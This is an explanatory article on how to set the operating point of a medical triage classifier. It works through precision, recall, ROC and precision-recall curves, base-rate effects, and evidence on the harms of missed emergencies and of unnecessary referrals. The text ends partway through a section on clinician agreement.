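# Choosing the operating point of a medical triage AI: precision, recall and missed emergencies

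## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of triage error

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments, telephone lines and health apps do it because patients arrive faster than clinicians can see them and some cannot safely wait. An AI system that helps with triage typically gives each patient a score and flags those above a threshold as emergencies. Lowering the threshold catches more of the true emergencies but also flags more people who could have waited, and raising it does the reverse. The pair of error rates at a given threshold is called the operating point. Whoever runs the system has to choose it, because no real classifier separates emergencies from other patients perfectly.

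### Who does the sorting

In hospitals, a nurse usually does the triage. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the scale that 94% of US emergency departments use, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The nurse looks first for patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention, then for patients at high risk, and sorts the remaining, stable patients by how many of the department's resources they will probably need. A check of vital signs can then identify patients whom the earlier steps rated as less urgent than they are. Nurses find it hard to do this consistently, and studies cited in the handbook put their accuracy in assigning the level at 59%. A triage AI therefore joins a human process that already has many errors.

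Patients who phone for medical help often speak first to someone who is not a clinician. England's urgent-care line, NHS 111, received 19.9 million calls between April 2025 and March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). A trained call handler starts each triage using NHS Pathways, a software system that puts life-threatening problems first, as described on the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Clinicians then assessed 45% of the triaged calls. Of the final recommendations, 12% were for an ambulance, 7% for an emergency department and 9% for self-care.

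Software now does some triage directly with patients. In July 2026, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announced an AI triage tool in the NHS App that adapts its questions to the patient's answers and directs them to a family doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028. Asking a general chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until Monday is also a request for triage, however the product is labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. In an OpenAI survey covered in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, 55% of US adults who had recently used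 AI for their health had used it to check or explore symptoms.

### What a triage classifier puts out

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes triage software that three emergency departments in one US health system adopted. When a patient arrives, the software uses their age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that they will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. If either of the first two reaches its threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation on screen within seconds, with a short explanation, and can overrule it.

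Every such system has two basic parts, a scoring function and a threshold. In the notation of *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the function *s* assigns patient *x* the score *s(x)*, and the classifier flags *x* when *s(x)* > τ, where τ (tau) is the threshold. Everything the model has learned from past patients is in *s*. Someone chooses τ afterwards and can change it quickly without retraining the model.

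A five-level scale needs several thresholds, but researchers usually collapse the levels into two groups when they count errors. *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system*, for example, treats red and orange as urgent, and yellow, green and blue as non-urgent. Under-triage then means that staff assigned a non-urgent level to a patient who turned out to need urgent care, and over-triage means that they assigned an urgent level to a patient who turned out not to need it.

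### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a telehealth service receives 10,000 contacts, and 200 of them are true emergencies. The numbers are invented and conveniently round. With the threshold at a middling value, the classifier sorts the contacts like this:

| | True emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
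| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The table shows 40 missed emergencies and 490 false alarms. The basic measures are all fractions calculated from this table, with different denominators.

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of true emergencies that the classifier flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-emergencies that it flags (490 of 9,800, or 5%). Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged, which is the remaining 95%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies (160 of 650, or 25%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are not emergencies (9,310 of 9,350, or 99.6%).

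Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that recall and specificity start from the patient's true outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the decision. Precision and negative predictive value start from the classification, which the nurse can see. At this threshold, each alert has a one-in-four chance of being real, and the nurse experiences this all day. She can't see the 80% recall, because the 40 missed patients never produced an alert.

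The negative predictive value of 99.6% is less reassuring than it sounds. A classifier that flagged nobody would score 98%, because 98% of contacts are not emergencies.

Moving the threshold gives other operating points for the same classifier. Three of them, with the middle one being the table above, are enough to see the whole pattern:

| | Point A (lenient) | Point B (middle) | Point C (strict) |
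|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Emergencies caught | 190 | 160 | 100 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 490 | 98 |
| All flagged cases | 2,150 | 650 | 198 |
| Precision | 9% | 25% | 51% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

Loosening the threshold from C to B catches 60 more emergencies and adds 392 false alarms, about 6.5 for each extra emergency. Loosening it from B to A catches another 30 and adds 1,470 false alarms, or 49 for each. This ratio rises as the threshold loosens for any reasonable classifier, because the emergencies it has not yet caught are the ones that look most like ordinary complaints. Whether catching one more emergency justifies 49 false alarms depends on the harm involved, which the table does not measure.

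Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is nearly useless here. It is 98.02% at point C, only 80.3% at point A, and 98% if the system flags nobody. As Flores and colleagues note, accuracy treats a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally bad.

Point A has real counterparts. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* evaluated an app on stable walk-in patients at an emergency department. The app placed a patient in the more urgent category after any "yes" to a high-acuity screening question. This rule has no visible score but works like a very low threshold. The app rarely under-triaged anyone and had low specificity, as expected from its deliberately cautious design.

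The denominator of a published error rate also needs checking. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. One of the underlying studies divided its 14 under-triaged cases by all 126 assessments, rather than by the number of urgent patients. By that method, point B has an under-triage rate of 0.4% (40 of 10,000), even though the classifier misses one emergency in five.

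### Drawing the two curves

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls from a level where the classifier flags nobody. With recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, point C sits near the centre of the plot (50% recall, 51% precision), B is to its right and much lower, and A is far to the right, near the bottom. The curve ends where the classifier flags everyone, at 100% recall and 2% precision. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all contacts that are true emergencies. A classifier that scored patients at random would trace a flat line at 2% precision.

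The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which came from signal detection theory and later became standard in radiology, plots recall against the false-positive rate. It starts in the bottom left corner, where nobody is flagged, and rises almost vertically to C (1% false-positive rate, 50% recall). It then bends through B (5%, 80%) and flattens out through A (20%, 95%) to the top right corner, where everyone is flagged. Random scores would give the diagonal between these corners.

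For a given set of patients, the two curves hold the same information. *Resolving power* (2023), a paper on evaluation metrics, cites a proof by Davis and Goadrich that each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other. But the curves look very different. Moving from B to A on the ROC curve raises the false positive rate by only 15 percentage points, and A still looks excellent. On the precision-recall curve, the same move cuts precision from 25% to 9%. This is because the ROC curve divides false alarms by the 9,800 patients without an emergency, while precision compares them with the few real emergencies among the alerts.

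A manager cannot read the workload off the ROC curve without multiplying by the service's own volume and base rate. The precision-recall curve shows directly how often an alert will be a real emergency. Van Calster and colleagues object that it leaves out the patients whom the classifier correctly did not flag, since sparing people an unnecessary intervention is a large part of a medical classifier's purpose. They also note that thresholds are hard to see on either curve, and describe an alternative plot with the threshold on the horizontal axis. In their experience, neither curve adds much once a reader has the summary figures and a measure of clinical usefulness. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, see more value in the curves as a way of communicating with the people who will deploy a model. That view seems more accurate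 for a service that has not yet picked its threshold, because the curve shows the options available, though the thresholds need to be marked on it.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

Precision mixes the two groups of patients, so it changes when the mix changes. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate. Out of all contacts, a share *r*π are caught emergencies and a share *f*(1 − π) are false alarms. Bayes' rule then gives

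precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

At point B, precision is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 25%. The calculation is quicker to do mentally with odds. The odds that an alert is real equal the odds of an emergency before the alert multiplied by *r*/*f*. Before any alert, the odds are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Point A multiplies them by 4.75, B by 16 and C by 50, which gives roughly 1 to 10, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1.

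If the classifier at point B keeps the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision rises to 64% in an emergency department where 10% of patients are emergencies, and falls to 3% on a general advice line where two contacts in a thousand are.

A real case shows how strongly precision depends on how common the disease is. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Its recall was 95%, the same as at point A, and its false-positive rate was 36%, compared with 20% at A. Yet its precision was 72%, compared with 9% at A, because almost half of the women had the disease. *Optimizing Decision Boundaries*, an online tutorial, gives the opposite case, in which a model looks for a rare event in laboratory data.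 Nearly half of that model's positive calls are wrong, even though its specificity is 99.6%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each look inside one group only, so a change in the mix need not affect them. The condition is that emergencies at the new site resemble emergencies at the old one, and likewise for the non-emergencies. Flores and colleagues call this label shift: the proportions change and the patients within each group do not. It often fails to hold exactly. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. One likely reason is that illness in a low-risk population tends to be earlier and milder. A classifier that hospital data produced may therefore lose recall on a telephone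 line as well as precision. (Where only the base rate differs, precision can be corrected with the formula above.)

### What the area under a curve leaves out

Developers often summarise a whole curve in one number, the area under it. For the ROC curve, this area is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

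With straight lines joining the example's points, the area under the ROC curve is about 0.94, whether the service runs at A and misses 10 emergencies or at C and misses 100. Most of that area, 0.78, lies to the right of A, where the classifier would flag more than a fifth of all non-emergencies, a workload many services could not staff. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the general point with a thought experiment. If all the ovarian model's probabilities were divided by 100, the area would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They conclude that there is no value of the area above which a model counts as useful.

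In *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction*, models that predicted the tumour marker HER2 from microscope slides had an ROC area of 0.71 to 0.74, which is middling but well above chance. At the default threshold, however, they found only 7% to 8% of the positive cases.

Many machine-learning papers instead recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when the event is rare. McDermott and colleagues found 424 publications that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation, and argue that it is wrong. They prove that the precision-recall area weights the false-positive rate at each threshold by the inverse of the share of patients flagged there. In the example, the classifier flags 2% of contacts at C and 21.5% at A, so a given false-positive rate counts about eleven times as heavily at C. Selecting models by this area therefore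 favours the strict end of the curve. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for comparing models where misses are very harmful, as in most triage, but it does not show which threshold to choose.

### Moving along a curve and getting a better one

Points A, B and C belong to one classifier. Moving from B to A changes only the threshold, which catches 30 more emergencies but adds 1,470 false alarms. Suppose instead that a better classifier, perhaps a new version that also has access to vital signs, catches 180 emergencies at the same 5% false-positive rate. It misses 20 fewer emergencies without adding any false alarms. The whole curve shifts up and to the left on the ROC plot, and up and to the right on the precision-recall plot.

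If one classifier's curve lies above another's everywhere, both areas rank it higher, as *Resolving power* explains. When the curves cross, the areas can rank the classifiers differently, and the precision-recall area favours the one that does better at low false-positive rates. A service that plans to operate near A should compare the curves there, and can reasonably buy the model with the smaller area.

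Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, does not improve the curve, because it keeps the patients in the same order. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian model and kept the threshold at 10%, recall rose but specificity and precision fell. The model had been underestimating risk, so recalibration raised more women's scores above the threshold, which moved the model to a different point on the same curve.

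Product claims can contain the same confusion. If a vendor announces that a new release catches 95% of emergencies where the old one caught 80%, the model may have improved, or the vendor may only have changed the operating point, as in the move from B to A. A buyer can find out by asking for the new release's recall at the old false-positive rate. If it is still 80%, only the operating point has moved.

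## What missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals cost

Moving from point B to point A adds 49 false alarms for each additional emergency caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how each kind of error affects people. Nearly all the evidence is observational, because it would be unethical to mis-triage patients at random. Hospitals also see their sickest patients first, so shorter waits can be associated with more deaths unless researchers adjust well for how ill patients were on arrival.

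### What a missed emergency does to the patient

The most direct evidence comes from 21 emergency departments that Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, runs in Northern California. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, followed 5,929 adults with one of three dangerous conditions: bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), a tear in the body's main artery (aortic dissection), or a major heart attack. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them, judged by the treatment each patient went on to need. After adjusting for age, vital signs, other illnesses and main complaint, the researchers estimated these times from arrival, in minutes:

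| | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection: chest scan ordered | 37 | 46 |
| Aortic dissection: beta-blocker ordered | 31 | 48 |
| Aortic dissection: left the department | 295 | 359 |
| Brain haemorrhage: head scan ordered | 13 | 15 |
| Brain haemorrhage: blood pressure drug ordered | 85 | 118 |
| Brain haemorrhage: left the department | 143 | 150 |

The aortic patients fared worst, waiting an extra 64 minutes before they moved on to definitive care. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that when the tear is close to the heart, 0.5% to 2% of patients die for each hour after symptoms begin. At those rates, an extra hour would mean one more death for every 50 to 200 such patients. This estimate is rough, and the study did not count deaths. The delays for brain haemorrhage are harder to interpret. A two-minute delay to a scan may not matter, the difference in total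 stay could be due to chance, and doctors disagree on how much early blood pressure treatment helps.

For heart attacks, under-triage changed the time to the first tests by less than a minute. All 21 departments have a fixed rule, separate from the triage scale, that nurses arrange a rapid electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) for suspected cases. The median time to order one was under five minutes whether or not the triage level was right, so the rule prevented most of the delay that under-triage could have caused.

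Several other conditions also need treatment quickly. Clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke generally have to start within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. Sepsis, the body's runaway response to an infection, can progress to organ failure within hours. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood, and the early signs (thirst, vomiting, stomach pain) are easy to mistake for a stomach bug. A patient wrongly advised about any of these conditions may seem only mildly ill at the time.

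Some evidence points the other way. *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, a prospective study of emergency patients, found no link between the delay to a doctor's first assessment and death in hospital (odds ratio 0.98 after adjustment for vital signs). It also found the problem described above, since patients with shorter stays in the department died more often, but not after adjustment for vital signs. The result is believable for emergency patients as a group, most of whom can wait, but it is weak evidence about the minority with a torn artery, whom a triage system exists to find.

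All these delays happened inside a hospital, where a nurse may look at the patient again and a doctor will eventually see everyone who stays. When an app wrongly recommends self-care, the delay can run to hours or days, so a miss by an app probably does more harm than a miss at a triage desk. There is little direct evidence. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage, but the studies are small for detecting rare harms. One of them covered 581 assessments, and even if none of those had led to harm, the true rate could still be about one in 200.

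### How often nurses miss emergencies

A triage AI has to be compared with the nurses it assists, whose record is worse than many people would guess. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.3 million adult visits to the same 21 departments between 2016 and 2020. The study used an algorithm to compare the level the nurse assigned with the tests and treatment that followed, as shown in each electronic record. In a blinded check of 200 records, clinicians agreed with the algorithm 96% of the time.

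By this measure, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, 3.3% too low and 28.9% too high. The 3.3% is a share of all visits. Among patients who went on to need a critical intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% at levels 1 or 2, so they missed about one in three. The misses included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 who were in septic shock. The false-positive rate was 16.6%. Together, the published figures imply that about 3% of visits were critical and that the nurses' precision at the top two levels was about 11%, close to point A in the example.

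Not all of the other eight were nurses' mistakes. A man whose chest pain turns out to be harmless still belonged at level 2 when he arrived. The algorithm uses information about what happened later, which the nurse did not have. The same caution applies to any AI that researchers score against outcomes.

After adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and people who took insulin or a common type of diabetes pill had a 30% higher risk than those who did not. Under-triage rates also differed threefold between departments, so a single average for nurses hides much of the variation. The Emergency Severity Index has since moved to a fifth version, which this study could not test.

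The same scale performed better in other studies. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients. Recall was 82% both for patients who died soon afterwards and for those who went to intensive care, with false-positive rates of 30% and 18% respectively. Recall in individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. Wandl and colleagues write that missing one critical patient in five would be "clearly an unacceptable rate" if nothing followed triage, but they consider the scale reasonable because doctors and nurses keep checking patients afterwards.

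The fullest Scandinavian figures come from Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, Norway. *Validation of a modified South African triage scale in a high-resource setting* (Markussen, Brevik and colleagues, 2023) covers 162,034 visits and defines severe illness as death within 24 hours or direct transfer from the emergency department to intensive care or an operating theatre.

| Patients | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Severely ill among those rated low |
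|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 69.6% | 11.5% | 23.1% | 1.7% |
| 18 to 65 | 85.8% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Over 65 | 88.0% | 28.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Medical | 91.3% | 31.4% | 12.9% | 0.6% |
| Surgical | 77.1% | 13.8% | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| All | 85.7% | 23.8% | 14.9% | 0.9% |

Markussen and colleagues report under-triage of 0.9%, which is the last column, but nurses rated 14.3% of the severely ill patients low.

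The same scale and rules produced quite different operating points for medical and surgical patients. Nurses flagged 91% of severely ill medical patients and 31% of those who were not severely ill. For surgical patients, the figures were 77% and 14%. This looks like movement along an ROC curve, though nobody at the hospital chose it. The same effect partly explains the low recall for children, since the department did not treat children with medical conditions.

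The Norwegian nurses also put 27% of all patients in the top two levels, compared with 18% in California. Some of their higher recall therefore comes from a more lenient operating point, and some from a different definition of severe illness. A vendor who claims its AI beats nurses needs to have scored the AI and the nurses on the same patients, against the same outcome, and at the same false-positive rate.

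Triage accuracy should be checked separately by age, because studies disagree about how it varies. In Bergen, recall was highest in patients over 65. Among Swedish ambulance nurses, according to *Pre-hospital triage performance and emergency medical services nurse's field assessment*, recall was 77% for patients over 65 and 87% for younger ones. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) found that, across 418,025 stays at one US hospital, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.82 for adults under 65 to 0.75 for those aged 80 and over. At the same triage level, the older group had almost twice the risk of dying or needing intensive care. An AI that learns from nurses' past triage levels could also learn to underestimate older patients' risk.

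Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In the four that compared an AI model directly with existing triage, the AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.065 to 0.12 higher, but this doesn't show how the two compare at a hospital's own threshold. In a scenario model with assumed base rates and thresholds, they project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there are three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical case caught.

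### What an unnecessary referral costs

A person referred unnecessarily has to travel, wait several hours, and often have blood tests or scans that find nothing. In the United States they also get a bill, which can run to hundreds of dollars even with insurance. In the Californian data, 373,958 visits, or 7% of the total, were assigned level 2 or 3 and then needed none of the tests or treatments that the scale counts. Markussen and colleagues acknowledge these burdens but maintain that over-triage does not endanger the patient's health as under-triage does. This is mostly right for the individual, though scans and treatments carry small risks.

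Unnecessary referrals also reduce a tool's credibility. The review of AI triage in primary care describes one tool where 53% of the patients rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. In another study it covers, only 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. Some of these patients correctly judged that they were fine. But a patient who has been sent to hospital twice for heartburn has less reason to go the third time.

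Staff react in the same way. The longest record of this comes from software that warns doctors about drug interactions, where clinicians override between about half and nearly all of the warnings. Many overrides are sensible because many warnings are trivial, but clinicians who get used to overriding also dismiss warnings that matter. In the example, 91% of alerts at point A are false. If staff there dismissed one alert in five without looking, the service would act on 152 of its 200 emergencies, fewer than the 160 it would catch at point B if staff heeded every alert. Precision therefore affects recall in practice, although it is not part of the recall formula.

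Third, unnecessary referrals can harm other patients by crowding emergency departments. Among 5.2 million people admitted through England's major emergency departments from April 2016 to March 2018, 30-day mortality rose steadily with time in the department beyond five hours. After adjustment, there was one extra death for every 82 patients who waited longer than six to eight hours for a ward bed. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* reports 44% higher 30-day mortality among patients who took more than four hours to reach the ward, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and time to surgery. *The impact of delays to admission from the emergency department* (Huang, Thind and colleagues, 2010) links admission delays of more than 12 hours at a Canadian hospital to 12% longer stays and 11% higher costs.

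Newer British data link deaths to crowding itself. Patient Safety Learning's *Overcrowding in A&E linked to 'hundreds of deaths' every week, study finds* (2026) describes a study of more than 19,000 adults at 134 departments, which averaged 175% occupancy. The chance of dying within 28 days rose by 1% for every 10% increase in occupancy. The 1% is almost certainly relative, because an absolute rise of one percentage point would imply thousands of deaths a week rather than hundreds. The data cover two weeks in March 2025, according to Hits Radio's *Overcrowding in A&E's 'increases risk of death'*.

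These studies establish fairly well that crowding and long waits are associated with more deaths. It is less clear whether false alarms cause much of the crowding. A large part of it comes from patients who need a ward bed and wait in the department because none is free. Cameron, Wood and Howlett (2026) write about these patients for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine. Someone an app sends in with a harmless rash is not one of them, because they don't need a ward bed.

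*The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) measured how much minor cases delay sicker patients, using 4.1 million visits to 110 departments in Ontario. Every ten extra minor cases in an eight-hour period added 2.1 minutes to the time before sicker patients saw a doctor and 5.4 minutes to their total stay. The study called this effect negligible, but its method may understate it. A minor case can hold up the triage nurse, the laboratory and the turnover of a cubicle, and the delay then passes down the queue to patients who arrive hours later. Estimates that include these later delays are substantially higher.

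Squires, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have*, simulated a large UK teaching hospital in which a fifth of patients had minor problems. Sending these patients to a family doctor on site between 9:00 and 17:00 cut the average stay of everyone else by 29 minutes and raised the share of sicker patients who finished within four hours from 61% to 67%. By the Ontario figures, removing every minor case, about half of all visits, would save sicker patients only about nine minutes each. The simulation relies on clinicians' estimates of how long each task takes, and its results shift when those estimates change. The true saving probably lies between the two estimates and depends on how full the department already is.

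### Tolerances medicine has already adopted

Someone setting a threshold might hope to borrow limits from another field, and the best-known ones come from trauma surgery. The American College of Surgeons asks trauma centres to keep under-triage below 5% and accepts over-triage of roughly 25% to 35%. These figures are based on expert consensus. Earlier guidance described under-triage of 5% to 10% as unavoidable, with an expected over-triage rate of 30% to 50%. The limits therefore began largely as a description of what good trauma systems could achieve, assuming that fewer misses would mean more false alarms.

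*Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* covered 4,922 injured patients aged 65 and over at the University Hospital in Kraków, Poland. Of those with severe injuries, 34.4% received a low-priority level. Many had head injuries but were still fully conscious, so they lacked the usual signs of danger.

The Kraków study compares its 34.4% with the 5% limit, which may not be a like-for-like comparison. Trauma centres commonly calculate their rates with a grid called the Cribari matrix. It divides the severely injured patients who did not get the full trauma team by *everyone* who did not get it, and the over-triaged patients by everyone who did. Kraków's figure divides by the severely injured. Applied to the three operating points from the example, and to a system that flags nobody, the two methods give these results:

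| | Point A | Point B | Point C | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, as share of unflagged patients | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| False alarms, as share of flagged patients | 91% | 75% | 49% | none flagged |
| Missed, as share of emergencies | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| False alarms, as share of non-emergencies | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

By the trauma centres' own method (the first two rows), every column meets the 5% limit on misses, even the one for a system that flags nobody. Points A, B and C all exceed the limit on false alarms, so a manager who followed the rules would make the threshold stricter than C, which already misses half the emergencies. By the other method (the last two rows), every column meets the limit on false alarms and only A comes near the limit on misses. The same two limits therefore favour a stricter threshold under one method and a looser one under the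 other. They make sense in a trauma centre, where severe injury is common among the patients assessed. Applying them at a base rate of 2% requires first deciding what they were meant to protect.

For chest pain, emergency doctors who answer surveys tend to accept a rate of serious heart problems of about 1% or lower in the 30 days after sending a patient home, and the American College of Emergency Physicians has used 1% to 2%. Doctors based these figures on what they felt able to defend, with some thought for the harm that further testing does to people without heart disease. Patients had little part in setting them. This rate is also a share of the people sent home, and it is demanding only because heart disease is fairly common among those who come to hospital with chest pain.

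This problem is most extreme for a phone app used by mostly healthy people. If two users in a thousand have an emergency, an app that tells everyone to stay at home has a miss rate of 0.2%, well within the chest-pain tolerance, even though it misses every emergency. An app with point A's error rates would catch 19 of the 20 emergencies among 10,000 users and refer about 2,000 people unnecessarily. A tolerance for an app has to state the share of emergencies it may miss and, separately, how many unnecessary referrals local services can absorb.

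### Whether over-triage is the safe error

Evidence on crowding suggests that over-triage can harm patients, though designers of triage tools often treat it as the safe error. Each unnecessary arrival takes up a nurse, a cubicle and a place in the laboratory queue, in departments where longer waits are associated with more deaths. A very low threshold can therefore harm people the classifier never scored, such as a woman with sepsis who arrives by ambulance and has to wait behind patients the app referred.

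The usual reply is that this harm is spread thinly over many patients, while a missed emergency falls on one person. The Ontario figures allow a rough check. If the example service handles its 10,000 contacts in a month and moves from B to A, and all 1,470 extra false alarms go to five average-sized departments, each department gets about three more minor cases per eight-hour period. Sicker patients at these departments then wait about 40 seconds longer for a doctor, which adds up to about 86 hours across roughly 7,500 people. In return, 30 more emergencies get help, with about three hours of added waiting for other people per emergency. Most people would accept that exchange, probably even if the true delay were several times longer.

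The average delay of 40 seconds falls mainly on patients who arrive at the busiest hours, when queues build up. In the simulation by Squires and colleagues, removing minor cases shortened the mean stay more than the median, because the patients who had been there longest gained most. *Complexity-Based Triage*, by Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues, names people who died in US waiting rooms, among them Esmin Green, a 49-year-old woman who had waited more than 24 hours in Brooklyn in 2008. It attributes some emergency department deaths to the combination of long waits and ineffective triage. Crowding also harms particular people, but records seldom link a death after a long wait to the threshold the way they link a missed emergency to it.

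The reply is therefore strongest where the receiving department has room. There, a false alarm takes up the patient's evening but barely affects anyone else, so a service can justify a lenient threshold. At a department already running at 175% occupancy, the same false alarm adds a patient to a queue in which a few extra minutes may matter to someone, so the cost ratio (the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more emergency) ought to be lower.

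## Measuring the curve: labels, base rates and sample size

Weighing 49 false alarms against one more caught emergency only makes sense if both numbers are accurate. They come from testing the classifier on past cases and comparing its flags with the truth. The result depends on who decides which cases were emergencies, how many emergencies the test contains and which cases are checked.

### What counts as an emergency

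A telephone service could count only callers who needed an ambulance as emergencies, or also include those who needed an emergency department straight away. On NHS 111, 12% of final recommendations are for an ambulance and another 7% for an emergency department. If those recommendations are right, the base rate would be about 12% under the narrow definition and about 19% under the wide one. Hospital models have other targets. *ELICITED* (2026) lists published models that predict hospital admission, critical outcomes, a return visit within 72 hours, or the level a nurse assigned. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) labels the same patients in two ways, by death in hospital and by unexpected transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

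The effect of the definition is easiest to see when the flags stay the same and only the label changes. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, compared nurses' triage levels with what later happened to 10,000 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, all of whom it admitted. If the triage level serves as the score, their counts give two points on the curve for each of three definitions:

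| Definition of an emergency | Emergencies | Flag level 1 only | Flag levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 281 | recall 43%, precision 10% | recall 84%, precision 4% |
| Died, or spent 8 or more days in intensive care | 440 | recall 41%, precision 15% | recall 86%, precision 6% |
| Died, or had any intensive care | 1,983 | recall 30%, precision 51% | recall 84%, precision 28% |

Every row uses the same nurses' decisions about the same patients. With levels 1 and 2 flagged, precision is seven times higher under the widest definition than under the narrowest, while recall barely changes. With only level 1 flagged, recall drops from 43% under the narrowest definition to 30% under the widest, because the widest includes patients who looked less ill on arrival. Two vendors could therefore report very different precision for tools that behave identically.

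Heerschap and colleagues used the nurse's recorded triage level as their main measure instead of patient outcomes. Prompt treatment can prevent a death or an intensive care stay, and the patient then counts as a false alarm even though triage was right. Hospitals also differ in whom they send to intensive care. In the Californian data, however, nurses missed about one critical patient in three, and a model that agreed perfectly with them would miss the same patients.

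The other option is to have clinicians read each case, using only the information available at the time, and judge what care the patient needed. This comes closest to the decision the classifier has to make and is probably the best choice for setting a threshold, but it is expensive, and clinicians often disagree.

### How far clinicians agree

In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 20 emergency physicians rated 667 written cases, with five physicians rating each. The four options were to monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Physicians could choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.545, even though a physician who chose two levels counted as agreeing with colleagues who chose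 either.

They classed 217 of the 667 cases, about a third, as ambiguous, and alpha for these was 0.041. A value near zero is unsurprising in a group selected for disagreement. The high threshold for entering the group is more informative. They averaged the squared distance between every pair of ratings and classed a case as ambiguous if the average was above 0.75. If three physicians choose the emergency department and two choose a doctor within 48 hours, the average is 0.6, and the case counts as consensus. Every ambiguous case therefore had at least two physicians who were two or more levels apart, for example one who would send the patient to hospital now and another who would let them wait weeks. Some "consensus" labels at the emergency department boundary, which matters most, may have been decided by a single vote.

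Other panels show similar disagreement. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians rated 112 psychiatric cases on a four-level scale, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time.

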